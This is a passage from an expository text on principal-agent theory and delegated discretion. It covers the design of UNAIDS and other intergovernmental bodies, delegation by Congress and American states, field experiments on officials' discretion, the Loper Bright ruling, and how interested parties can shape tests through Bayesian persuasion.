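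Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate more as these benefits grow, and less when their preferences differ widely or when an organisation's voting rules don't match the distribution of power among its members. A powerful state that expects to lose votes has little reason to hand over authority.

States can keep control by writing detailed rules instead of granting discretion. They can also screen the people they appoint, demand reports, set up a second body to check the first, and cut budgets or withdraw authority if they dislike the results. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that controlling an international organisation is not inherently harder than controlling a domestic agency. But several states usually have to agree to change a mandate or dismiss a director, so an agent may escape punishment when its principals disagree.

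### How six hostile agencies designed UNAIDS

*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* uses the origins of three organisations to test its model, in which a principal gives an agent discretion in return for effort. Unusually, the model predicts that conservative agents, who want less change than the principal does, should get more discretion the more they disagree with her, provided the work is a heavy burden for them.

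The WHO set up an AIDS programme in 1986, when many governments lacked the knowledge to deal with the disease and disliked discussing sex and drug use. By 1990, it had agreed to establish national programmes in 155 of its 166 member states. The World Bank and four United Nations (UN) bodies concerned with children, education, population and development started their own AIDS programmes.

By 1993, donors including the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted a single organisation to take over this work. The six agencies accepted that they should avoid overlap but opposed the merger. Each would have to spend years helping design a body that would then take over its programme. They also wanted the needs of people with AIDS, not the interests of donors, to guide the work. In the model's terms, they were conservative agents with a high effort cost.

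The donors first threatened to stop funding the six programmes. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that this threat was not credible, because each agency had a different speciality and the donors needed all of them. The donors then let the agencies design the new body, UNAIDS, through their own committee. Peter Piot, a Belgian doctor who worked for the WHO, chaired the committee and later became the first director of UNAIDS.

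The agencies initially wanted to select the board themselves and have it control spending and hiring. The final design did not go that far. States rotate through 22 seats, while every sponsoring agency has a permanent one. Non-governmental organisations have five seats, the first that any UN governing body had reserved for them. Only the states can vote, however, which limited the agencies' otherwise wide discretion.

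### Like-minded staff and staff who wanted more

In late 1973, Arab oil producers stopped exporting to the Netherlands and the United States. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialised countries, could release oil from a stockpile only if every member agreed, and France and the United Kingdom did not. Changing this rule would also have required every member's consent, so most members created a new body, the International Energy Agency.

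The OECD's staff had already discussed the need for a stronger energy organisation before the embargo, and they offered to help. They knew about stockpiles and shortages, while the United States had recently dismantled its office for emergency planning. The negotiations took up the staff's time, but the new agency would not take over the OECD's responsibilities. States welcomed the staff as partners, and the staff used their position to secure the right for the OECD's secretary-general to nominate the new agency's director.

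In the Caribbean, the experts wanted to go further than their most powerful principal did. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had brought Arab countries and Israel into one agreement on pollution in the Mediterranean, and its staff planned similar programmes for other seas. In 1980, they presented Caribbean governments with a draft plan of more than 60 projects. Experts from the region changed the plan, and 23 of 27 states adopted it in early 1981.

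The United States also wanted a programme, but it distrusted the staff's ambitions and their easy cooperation with Cuba. It paid about a third of UNEP's budget of $40 million. The new Reagan administration's budget office proposed cutting the whole contribution, but the government eventually made a smaller cut. UNEP's staff kept working on the programme, but the United States and other countries now vetted their suggestions thoroughly. The convention that 13 countries signed in 1983 lacked the specific targets and standards the staff had wanted.

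UNEP's staff behaved like the model's revisionist agents, who keep working despite the principal's restrictions. Their director called even the weaker convention a long stride in the right direction.

### Paying for effort or for consent

Of the three cases, only UNAIDS is hard to explain with the ally principle. The OECD's staff largely agreed with the states and got wide discretion. UNEP's staff disagreed with the United States and lost some discretion. Both results fit the ally principle as well as they fit the model. The Reagan administration was also cutting spending generally, so UNEP might have lost money even if its staff had been more cautious.

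The case of UNAIDS shows that hostile agents can get wide discretion, but not that they got it because they were hostile, or that agencies with milder objections would have got less. Testing this would require at least two conservative agents who faced similar burdens but disagreed with the states to different degrees. Comparing UNAIDS with the OECD's staff wouldn't be enough, because the OECD's staff also had a much lighter burden.

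The agencies' power to obstruct offers another explanation. Johnson and Urpelainen acknowledge that the six agencies could have withheld their information and contacts from a body that donors imposed on them, or even used these to undermine it. But in their model, an unwilling agent merely shirks. They defend this assumption by arguing that sabotage takes effort, is easier to trace than shirking and could get an agency excluded from later negotiations.

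The example of the firm's owner shows how much the assumption matters. With a manager at b = 0.35, she loses 0.083 if she designs the budget system herself and 0.096 if she gives him the discretion he requires, so she designs it herself. Now suppose he can obstruct any system she imposes, adding 0.02 to her loss. Designing it herself would then give her a loss of 0.103, so she lets him design it. His expertise and effort cost are unchanged, so he gains discretion only because he can obstruct her.

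The donors' accounts fit this explanation well. A senior Dutch official complained that the agencies' employees had proved too powerful. The donors also believed that UNAIDS would fail without the agencies' support, because it would need their cooperation long after the design was finished. Piot's appointment looks more like a concession to the WHO than a way to get it to do careful design work.

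Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If effort was the obstacle, the donors could have paid the agencies for their staff's time, or rewarded good work with other responsibilities. Such payments would have done little to prevent obstruction unless they also compensated the agencies for the programmes they were about to lose. Otherwise, the donors would have had to build their own contacts in the affected countries to stop depending on the agencies. The case can't show which explanation matters more, because the same six agencies had both the knowledge and the power to obstruct.

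### What 180 organisations can show

Johnson and Urpelainen also drew a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a yearbook and scored each on how involved the staff of existing organisations were in its creation. An organisation scored 0 if states designed it alone, 1 if staff only provided support services, and 2 if staff contributed to the design itself. It also scored 1 if the records showed that staff took part but not how deeply.

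To measure each organisation's need for expertise, they searched its name and yearbook entries for keywords. They classed an organisation as highly technical if they found words such as "research", "satellite" or "statistics", and as mainly a place for governments to talk if they found words such as "forum", "minister" or "parliament". They counted the rest as average.

| Need for expertise | Organisations | States designed it alone | Staff gave support only | Staff had broad discretion |
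| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 39 | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| Average | 102 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High | 39 | 23% | 56% | 21% |

International staff helped design 115 of the 180 organizations. The correlation between the need for expertise and the depth of staff involvement is 0.27. States usually designed forums such as the League of Arab States by themselves, but usually involved existing international staff in designing the other organizations. These findings support the fairly unsurprising claim that states bring in experts when they need them.

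The evidence that experts also get more discretion when they are needed more is much weaker. Broad discretion is no more common among highly technical organisations than among average ones. If the 39 forums are left out, the correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.02. Where international staff took part at all, they had broad discretion in 35% of average organisations and 27% of highly technical ones. There are too few cases to show a decline, since two more highly technical organisations with broad discretion would have closed the gap.

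Johnson and Urpelainen point out that their cautious scoring understates how often staff had broad discretion, which could hide a trend. They also found that, among organisations founded at similar times to deal with similar issues, those that international staff had helped to create still needed more expertise than those that states had created alone, by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference between organisations whose designers had broad discretion and all the others was only 0.16, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

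The sample cannot test the claim that disagreement increases discretion, because it contains no measure of the staff's preferences or effort costs. Johnson and Urpelainen considered these too specific to each case to score across so many organisations. The sample also leaves out organisations that states wanted but never created. According to the model, these should include cases where states needed expertise but couldn't get it on acceptable terms.

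Another weakness is that the keywords measure how technical an organisation's work is, whereas the theory depends on whether states know enough to design the organisation. Johnson and Urpelainen use the International Monetary Fund to illustrate a score of 0, because representatives of 45 countries negotiated its design in 1944. The Fund's work is highly technical, but governments had their own economists.

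### When control makes the expert less useful

In *Competence versus Control*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) argue that principal-agent theory concentrates too much on what the agent knows and the principal doesn't. They see power as the more basic problem. An organisation with expertise, credibility or a local network is hard to control because its principal needs what it provides and fears the trouble it could cause. If the principal controls it tightly, she may weaken the qualities that made it useful. They call this the governor's dilemma.

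UNAIDS fits this description well. The agencies had openly condemned the merger, so the donors already knew what the agencies wanted and needed a way to proceed without them. States had created these agencies and could take back their mandates, but they could not simply transfer the trust and contacts that the staff had built over the years.

The manager in the budget example also has power, because he can refuse to work. But his expertise stays the same whatever the owner does, and discretion only persuades him to use it. For Abbott and colleagues, by contrast, control can destroy competence. An election observer whom the government visibly directs is of little use to it, however hard he works, because nobody will believe his report. They also expect these arrangements to be unstable, since a principal who tightens control will see performance suffer, and one who loosens it will see the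 agent pursue its own goals.

Dan Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019) presents evidence from more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies that control can harm performance. Projects generally did worse in less predictable countries, and the decline was steeper for agencies whose political overseers left them less autonomy. This resembles the uncertainty principle, because staff freedom mattered more where planners at headquarters could foresee less. The project ratings came from the agencies' own evaluation systems, and some agencies may judge themselves more leniently than others. But leniency that was the same in every country would not explain why the gap between agencies widens in less predictable ones.

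### Staff who shape what states want

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), object that states are not the only source of international organisations' power. In their account, people defer to a bureaucracy because its rules seem impersonal and its staff seem expert. Staff can use this authority to define problems and classify people, for example as refugees. This may change what governments want.

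The formal models leave out this kind of influence because they fix both sides' preferences before the agent acts. Yet the WHO's statements on AIDS gave governments a standard to cite for their own policies, and UNEP's staff publicised the Caribbean's pollution before states asked for a programme. Johnson and Urpelainen accept that experts who create the demand for a new organisation may be able to choose how much discretion they have. But such influence is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because governments that came to share UNEP's concern may simply have found out that the sea was polluted.

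Barnett and Finnemore also describe staff who follow their own rules so closely that they lose sight of the organisation's purpose. Such staff may work hard and want the same outcome as the states, so a principal who looks only for laziness or bias would miss the problem.

Other critics think the theory assumes too much conflict. In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson describe managers who identify with their organisation and find serving it rewarding. Close supervision frustrates these stewards, but a principal who gives a self-interested manager the same trust is likely to regret it. The OECD's energy staff behaved rather like stewards, since they had wanted a stronger organisation before most governments did.

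But people devoted to a cause can still disagree with their principal. Staff at the six AIDS agencies could sincerely put patients' needs first and yet oppose what donors wanted. Such stewards need no reward for their effort, but their goals still differ from the principal's.

Staff may also follow one principal more closely than the others. In *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan studied the policy reforms that the World Bank attaches to its loans. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations had to make fewer reforms, and in less sensitive areas. Clark and Dolan found no sign that these countries were trading votes for American help. They suggest that the Bank's staff design programmes to suit American preferences without being told to, perhaps without noticing. They infer this from the pattern of reforms, and countries that vote with the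 United States may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. If they are right, the staff's preferences are closer to those of the United States than to those of other members, so the staff are not neutral despite their formal independence.

### What UN reform has meant for UNAIDS

The agencies' design for UNAIDS still affects its future three decades later. In September 2025, as part of a cost-cutting reform called UN80, the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and moving its capacity and expertise into other parts of the UN system. The proposal surprised the UNAIDS board, according to Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’*. UNAIDS was already carrying out a slower plan, under which the board would consider in mid-2027 how to shrink the secretariat further and eventually close it in its current form.

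The board rejected the proposal in October 2026. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that UNAIDS will become a smaller "hub" for leadership, coordination, data and support for communities. A working group recommended that the sponsoring agencies, now eleven, carry out most of the technical work, which would return to them much of the role that the founding agencies had fought to keep in 1993.

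The NGO seats have also lasted. NGOs still cannot vote, but civil society groups campaigned against the closure, and the NGO delegation will nominate two members of the team that plans the transition. The board's voting members all agreed, so nobody can say how much this influenced them. But the donors' concession in the 1990s gave other groups a permanent place in later negotiations. In the formal model, the agent makes one choice and the principal bears the consequences once, whereas an agent who designs an institution can affect what the principal is able to do for decades.

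The vote did not protect UNAIDS from a lack of money. Its staff had already fallen from 608 to 294, according to Cullinan. A donor can reduce its contribution without a majority on the board, as the United States did with UNEP.

These cuts also show how difficult it is to measure agency slack. Heldt, Mello and colleagues count budget and staff cuts as signs of slack, so by their measure UNAIDS would now look like a badly behaved agent, even though the whole UN is short of money. In a speech making the case for closing UNAIDS, Amina Mohammed called it one of the UN's major success stories (United Nations, *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*).

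The smaller UNAIDS will remain responsible for data and targets, so states will still rely on its staff to tell them how serious the epidemic is. In 2007, UNAIDS lowered its estimate of the number of people living with HIV from 39.5 million to 33.2 million. Most of the change came from better surveys, especially in India, and the revision doesn't prove anyone had inflated the earlier estimate. But states had no comparable global count of their own to check that estimate against.

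## Discretion for regulators and other public officials

A legislature can define an agency's discretion in law and leave courts to enforce the limits, which the member states of an international organisation usually can't do. In both cases, though, several bodies usually have to agree before anyone can reverse a decision by the agency or organisation.

### Limits in the statute and checks afterwards

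Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare the United States Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can work out the details of a policy in its own committees, or pass a vague law and let an agency fill them in. Airline safety suits delegation because it requires expertise and wins few votes, and because Congress and the agency both want fewer accidents. Congress does better to write tax law itself, because legislators gain support by granting tax breaks.

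A law can also set both a floor and a ceiling, for example by letting an agency support crop prices at 60% to 90% of an official benchmark. The principal in the running model needed only a ceiling because she knew the direction of her agent's bias. A legislature often doesn't know this, since its laws outlast the government that first applies them.

Suppose future officials will want either 0.2 more regulation than the legislature does or 0.2 less. The legislature should allow every action from 0.2 to 0.8. Officials who want more regulation never choose less than 0.2, so the floor doesn't affect them, and the ceiling doesn't affect officials who want less. The average loss is 0.029 with either group, so the legislature loses nothing by not knowing the direction of the bias. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* applies the same idea to voters who write a constitution before they know what future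 politicians will want. The voters should set both a floor and a ceiling. These limits should be further apart if the voters are more uncertain about the state, and closer together if they are more uncertain about the politicians' preferences.

Besides limiting what an agency may decide, a law can prescribe how the agency decides, for instance by requiring public hearings. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that legislatures use such procedures to control policy because an agency's decisions are hard to correct later. Suppose the House of Representatives wants an action of 0.3, the Senate 0.5 and the president 0.6, and they pass a law meant to produce 0.4. An agency that wants 0.8 can choose 0.6, because the president will block any new law that lowers it. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast equated discretion with the room that disagreement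 among the House, Senate and president leaves the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran reply that Congress can set a tighter limit in advance. If the original law had included a ceiling of 0.45, a court could have enforced it without a new law.

Checks on an agency after it has acted include committee hearings, budget cuts and lawsuits. Congress doesn't have to watch every agency, because interest groups will complain if an agency harms them. Congress rarely punishes agencies, which may mean that they ignore it, or that they fear it so much that they rarely give it a reason to punish them.

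Procedures don't necessarily give politicians more control. Woods used a survey of state administrators to study three kinds of required analysis, including cost-benefit tests. Where agencies had to carry out such analyses, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over the rules, which is the opposite of what the control theory predicts. However, the survey measured only perceptions, and politicians may demand more analysis from agencies they already struggle to influence.

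### What Congress delegated after 1947

Epstein and O'Halloran measured the discretion in 257 major federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Using summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, they calculated the share of each law's main provisions that gave the executive branch a decision to make. They then checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint and reduced this share in proportion to the number they found. For example, a law that delegates in 10 of its 40 main provisions (25%) and contains 7 of the 14 constraints scores 12.5%.

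| Constraint written into the law | Share of laws |
| --- | --- |
| Special procedures for making decisions | 79% |
| Duty to report | 55% |
| Limit on spending | 50% |
| Expiry date for the delegated power | 50% |
| Duty to consult others | 29% |
| Right of appeal for those affected | 26% |
| Veto by Congress | 13% |
| Review by an outside body | 7% |

The average law delegated authority in 28% of its provisions and scored 18% for discretion. Only nine laws scored above 50%, while 25 delegated nothing, including the tax code of 1954, which had 71 main provisions. Over the period, Congress delegated at a fairly steady rate but added more constraints, so discretion declined.

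Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower, or more than a fifth of the average score, when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress. This supports the ally principle. Discretion was higher in more complex policy areas, as the uncertainty principle predicts. Epstein and O'Halloran judged complexity mainly by how many hearings the responsible committee held. Complexity and party conflict had effects of similar size.

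The evidence on complexity is the weaker of the two, because committees also hold hearings to build support for a bill, and a committee may be busy because its subject is controversial rather than technical. The discretion score is also crude, since it treats a duty to report the same as a duty to obtain Congress's approval, and a minor provision the same as a major one.

Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress gave agencies more discretion when the committee responsible for a bill held more extreme views than the rest of its party. (Their numbered list of predictions has this reversed, but both their argument and their results support it.) The Agriculture Committee, for example, represented farmers much more strongly than Congress as a whole, and farm laws gave the executive a good deal of discretion. The ally principle therefore has to account for the alternative to delegating,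 since a moderately biased agency may be the best choice if the legislature's own experts are even more biased.

### How much detail state legislatures write

Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared 48 American states because institutions hardly change within one national legislature, so studying one can't show how they affect delegation. They counted the words each state added in 1995–96 to its laws on medical care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and treated length as a sign of control. The average state added 24,681 words. In a law on managed care, for example, Alaska used about 600 words to tell its health department to set up pilot projects, whereas Massachusetts used more than 3,000 and specified whom to enroll and how.

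Huber and colleagues expected a legislature to write more detailed laws if it disagreed with the governor, who strongly influences the agencies, and if it had the ability. They measured ability by legislators' pay, since better-paid legislators tend to stay in office longer and don't need another job. The figures in the table are calculated from their estimates for the 38 states outside the South. Each shows how many more words a state would add than if the governor's party controlled both chambers.

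| Legislators' annual pay | Opposition controls both chambers | The same, with a legislative veto | Opposition controls one chamber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
| $30,000 | 42,600 | 17,100 | −4,700 |
| $40,000 | 65,100 | 39,600 | 400 |

Conflict with the governor led to longer laws, as the ally principle predicts, but only where legislators could write them and agree on them. If the opposition held both chambers and had no veto, conflict had a positive effect once legislators' pay exceeded about $11,000, as it did in 29 of the 48 states. The negative figures in the table are harder to explain, since low ability should weaken the effect of conflict rather than reverse it. They may just result from fitting straight lines to 38 states.

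The legislative veto, which lets legislators reject an agency's rules after it has written them, reduced the added text by about 25,500 words where the opposition controlled both chambers. Legislatures therefore seem to treat limits in the statute and later checks on the agency as substitutes. A legislature may pass a short law because it expects to block any rule it dislikes, so a short law doesn't prove that the legislature trusts its agency.

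In the South, party conflict had no clear effect. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the region's conservative Democrats, whose policies were closer to those of Republicans.

These results provide little support for the uncertainty principle. Under that principle, a more expert agency should receive more discretion. Huber and colleagues found no such effect when they measured expertise by the salary of the agency's head or of its staff, though salaries are a poor measure of knowledge. The effect of legislators' ability fits the principle better, because a legislature that knows more has less to gain from giving discretion to an agency that disagrees with it.

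*The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), develops the same argument with data on state Medicaid laws. Their case study of Michigan also confirms the importance of divided government.

### Which conclusions depend on the model

Bendor and Meirowitz keep the choice between acting alone and delegating to an agent with different goals, but relax standard assumptions about the shape of preferences and the number of policy dimensions. The ally principle illustrates why risk aversion matters so little to the theory. If the principal in the running model cares about distance rather than squared distance, her best ceiling is still 1 − b.

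Bendor and Meirowitz find that many more results depend on an assumption that researchers had largely ignored, namely that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. In the running model, one unknown fact, the state, affects every action in the same way, so an agent who learns it can always produce the outcome he wants.

Suppose instead that a legislature knows the effects of its old rules, which give it a loss of 0.06, but any new rules would have side effects that even the agency can't foresee. These add v to the legislature's expected loss. Delegating to an agency with a bias of 0.2 and full freedom gives the legislature an expected loss of 0.04 + v, so it should delegate only if v is below 0.02. Greater uncertainty about side effects makes delegation less attractive, contrary to the uncertainty principle. But if v is the same for every agency, the legislature still prefers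 the one whose goals are closest to its own.

The finding that Congress delegates more in complex areas makes sense only if agencies can resolve much of the complexity. If a subject is complex because nobody knows what a new policy will do, expertise gives Congress little reason to delegate.

### Whether discretion helped in practice

The studies of statutes show when legislatures give discretion, but not whether they benefit from it. Researchers have tested this more directly by changing how much discretion officials had, or by comparing decision-makers who used it to different degrees.

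For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre. For a random group of plants, the regulator raised inspections to the minimum the rules prescribe, which roughly doubled the usual rate, and it had to assign the extra visits at random. In an earlier draft, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet they reduced their pollution only slightly.

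Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator concentrated its usual inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chose led to three times more abatement than a random one. This figure comes from simulations with a model of how plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. The regulator had poor information about pollution, but its judgement was still valuable because a random draw used no information.

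*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 600 officers who buy supplies for the government in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. Monitors normally have to approve their purchases. The experiment gave some officers part of this authority, others performance pay, and others both. The added authority alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9% without reducing quality.

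Autonomy lowered prices most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, since officers with prompt monitors had little need for it. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly, because a bonus is of little use to an officer who can't get a purchase approved. In a 2019 draft, Bandiera and colleagues explain this by treating the monitors as a second set of agents with their own aims. On this account, the government should give authority to whichever group has goals closer to its own, much as Congress avoids relying on an extreme committee.

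The experiment could not show how autonomy would change who applies for these jobs. VoxDev's *Autonomy* warns that autonomy might attract dishonest officers, although it might also improve the quality of the monitors. It suggests replacing advance approval of purchases with rigorous audits afterwards. Officers would have more discretion but would still have to account for how they used it.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found the opposite for hiring managers. It studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The data covered 300,000 hires, according to *Who's Better at Making Hiring Decisions* (2015). An early version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, and that it increased new workers' job tenure by about 15%.

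Managers could still reject the test's recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who did so more often hired worse workers. They should have hired better workers if they were acting on information the test didn't capture, so managers must often have overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. In a 2015 interview, Hoffman said he suspected that they were overconfident about what they could learn from applicants.

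The firms didn't assign discretion at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The study also measures the quality of hires mainly by how long they stayed, although a manager might reasonably prefer a better worker who leaves sooner. It shows that firms would probably gain by allowing fewer exceptions, but not that every exception was a mistake.

The three studies differ most in what the principal would use in place of the expert's judgement. For the inspectors in Gujarat the alternative was a random draw, while for the hiring managers it was a useful test. Such a test makes discretion much less valuable in the running model. Without any information, a principal whose expert has a bias of 0.2 reduces her loss from 0.083 to 0.029 by giving him discretion under the best ceiling. If a test tells her whether the state is in the lower or upper half of the scale,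 her loss from deciding alone falls to 0.021, and discretion within the correct half reduces it only to 0.019. If the expert's bias is 0.25 or more, she should follow the test and give him no discretion.

### What Loper Bright changed

In the United States, a vague law's value to an agency depends on who decides what it means. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck et al.) describes how the rules have changed. Under a 1944 decision, *Skidmore v. Swift*, courts relied on an agency's view if they found it persuasive. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court required them to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous law if that reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so courts now decide what ambiguous laws mean.

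*Chevron* in effect gave agencies a list of permitted actions. Suppose a law's wording could reasonably support any action from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agency's bias is 0.2. If the agency chooses within that range, the legislature's average loss is 0.034. If a court that shares the legislature's goals always chooses 0.5, the loss is 0.083. If the agency only advises the court, which then decides for itself, the loss is at least 0.061.

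This comparison exaggerates the effect of the ruling, because courts did not take over every choice agencies make. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) points out that *Loper Bright* concerns whether an agency has the legal authority it claims. Courts use a separate doctrine, hard-look review, to judge whether the agency's reasons for a policy are sound.

Congress can also still grant discretion if it does so clearly. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes a lawyer who says that a general power to make rules is no longer enough for a court to defer, and that the law has to give the agency some discretion over the question at issue. Legislators who couldn't agree on a detail could once leave it to the agency by writing a vague law. Now a vague law may leave it to judges, who have less technical knowledge and whose preferences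 may differ from both Congress's and the agency's.

Early evidence suggests that agencies have become somewhat less likely to win in court. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. They applied *Chevron* deference in 77% of cases, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often in those cases than in the rest. This implies that agencies won about 77% of cases with deference and just over half without it.

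The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* counts 91 federal decisions in about the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, close to their earlier record in cases without deference, as one would expect if deference had ended. But the sample is small and, unlike the earlier one, includes decisions from outside the appeals courts. The Center, an advocacy group, also finds that courts have applied the ruling inconsistently. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts that agencies' win rates have fallen but welcomes this as a sign that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers.

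Justice Department lawyers, who defend agencies in court, see less change. One said on the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates had stayed fairly consistent. Lucero (2026) reports a similar account in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, in which appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

Win rates can also mislead. An agency that expects less deference may write more cautious rules, and its opponents may bring weaker cases because they expect more sympathy from judges. Agencies could then win as often as before, even with much less discretion. *Deference Realities* (2026) uses a theoretical model and about 500,000 published cases, and concludes that win rates reveal more about deference than these problems suggest.

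The Supreme Court abandoned deference partly on the grounds that agencies kept changing their interpretations when the government changed. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack tested this claim with two decades of rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron*. Agencies rarely reversed these interpretations afterwards, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. Those agencies used their discretion more steadily than the Supreme Court feared, but the study doesn't cover interpretations that never reached the appeals court.

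The ruling also makes the older studies of statutes harder to repeat. Huber and colleagues could treat a longer law as a sign of less discretion, but Congress may now need extra words to give an agency discretion that a vague phrase would once have provided.

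## Leaving evaluation to parties with a stake in the result

A court can hold an agency to the limits in its statute because the agency has to publish its rules. Similarly, the principal in the models of discretion can enforce a ceiling because she sees which action the agent took. She can't enforce it if the agent also produces the evidence she would need to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose the surgeon with a bias of 0.2 writes the only record of his operation. He can go as far as 1.2 and write down 0.8, so the patient's ceiling has no effect. She must either give him full freedom or decide alone. She should therefore let him decide only if his bias is below 0.29, instead of the 0.5 that applies when the ceiling can be enforced.

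Many principals still leave evaluation to someone with a stake in the result, usually because that party knows the most. Manufacturers test their own products, and companies hire their own auditors.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve systems, one in five of which is unsafe. The manufacturer tests them, and safe systems always pass. The table shows what happens to 100 systems under tests of different quality.

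| Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Systems that pass | Unsafe systems among them | Chance of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 94 | 14 | 14.9% |
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Danger is six times as likely after a pass on the 30% test as after a pass on the 90% test, but a regulator who sees only "pass" can't tell which test was used. If she thinks the two tests are equally likely, she should put the probability of danger at 9.1%, which is too low for the 30% test and too high for the 90% test.

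The regulator also can't tell from the pass rate whether the test is weak or strong. If 94% of systems pass, the test may be the weak one. But the strong test would also pass 94% if only one system in fifteen were unsafe, and then 0.7% of the systems that passed would be unsafe. To interpret the pass rate, she needs to know how many systems are unsafe, which is what she wanted to learn from the test.

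A manufacturer that only wants approval will choose the weakest test it can get away with, and if nobody else can see the test, it will choose one that catches nothing. A regulator who expects this learns nothing from a pass. If 80 of 100 systems are safe and she accepts at most a 10% chance of danger, she will refuse all 100, because each still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A manufacturer that used a strong test will be refused too, because it can't prove that it did.

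### How an honest test can mislead

Publishing the design of the test solves that problem but leaves another. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts are. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the investigation's exact design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report its result in full.

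Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just high enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

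The judge has reasoned correctly and nobody has lied to her. Yet she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at the evidence, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

The manufacturer can do the same with a public test. If the regulator accepts at most a 10% chance of danger, the manufacturer gets the most approvals with a test that catches 56% of unsafe systems. About 89 systems out of 100 then pass, and a system that passes has exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous. With a perfect test, only 80 would pass. If the regulator accepted a 15% chance of danger, the manufacturer would need to catch only 29% of unsafe systems, so a more lenient regulator gets weaker evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the evidence less informative.

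How much a test reveals depends on the kind of stake the tester has. A surgeon who always wants to go further than his patient by the same amount, b, would design a test that reveals everything. The test doesn't change how far she chooses to go on average, and a more accurate one brings each operation closer to what he wants as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow get a similar result for a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. He chooses a fully revealing study if his preferred policy depends mostly on the facts, and no study if it depends mostly on a fixed aim. How extreme the aim is doesn't affect his choice. A manufacturer that wants approval for every system is in the prosecutor's position.

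The regulator can protect herself if she can commit to a rule in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain of guilt would force the prosecutor to reveal everything. The regulator could announce that she will ignore any test that catches fewer than 90% of unsafe systems. She would then have to refuse a system that passed the 56% test, even though its risk was within her limit, and the manufacturer will press her to make an exception. She can also collect her own evidence. Because the manufacturer has designed its test to leave her only just willing to approve, even a little extra information can improve her decision.

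### Why operators write their own safety cases

In some industries, the party with a stake in the result provides the entire argument for safety, not just a test. The operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator then judges it.

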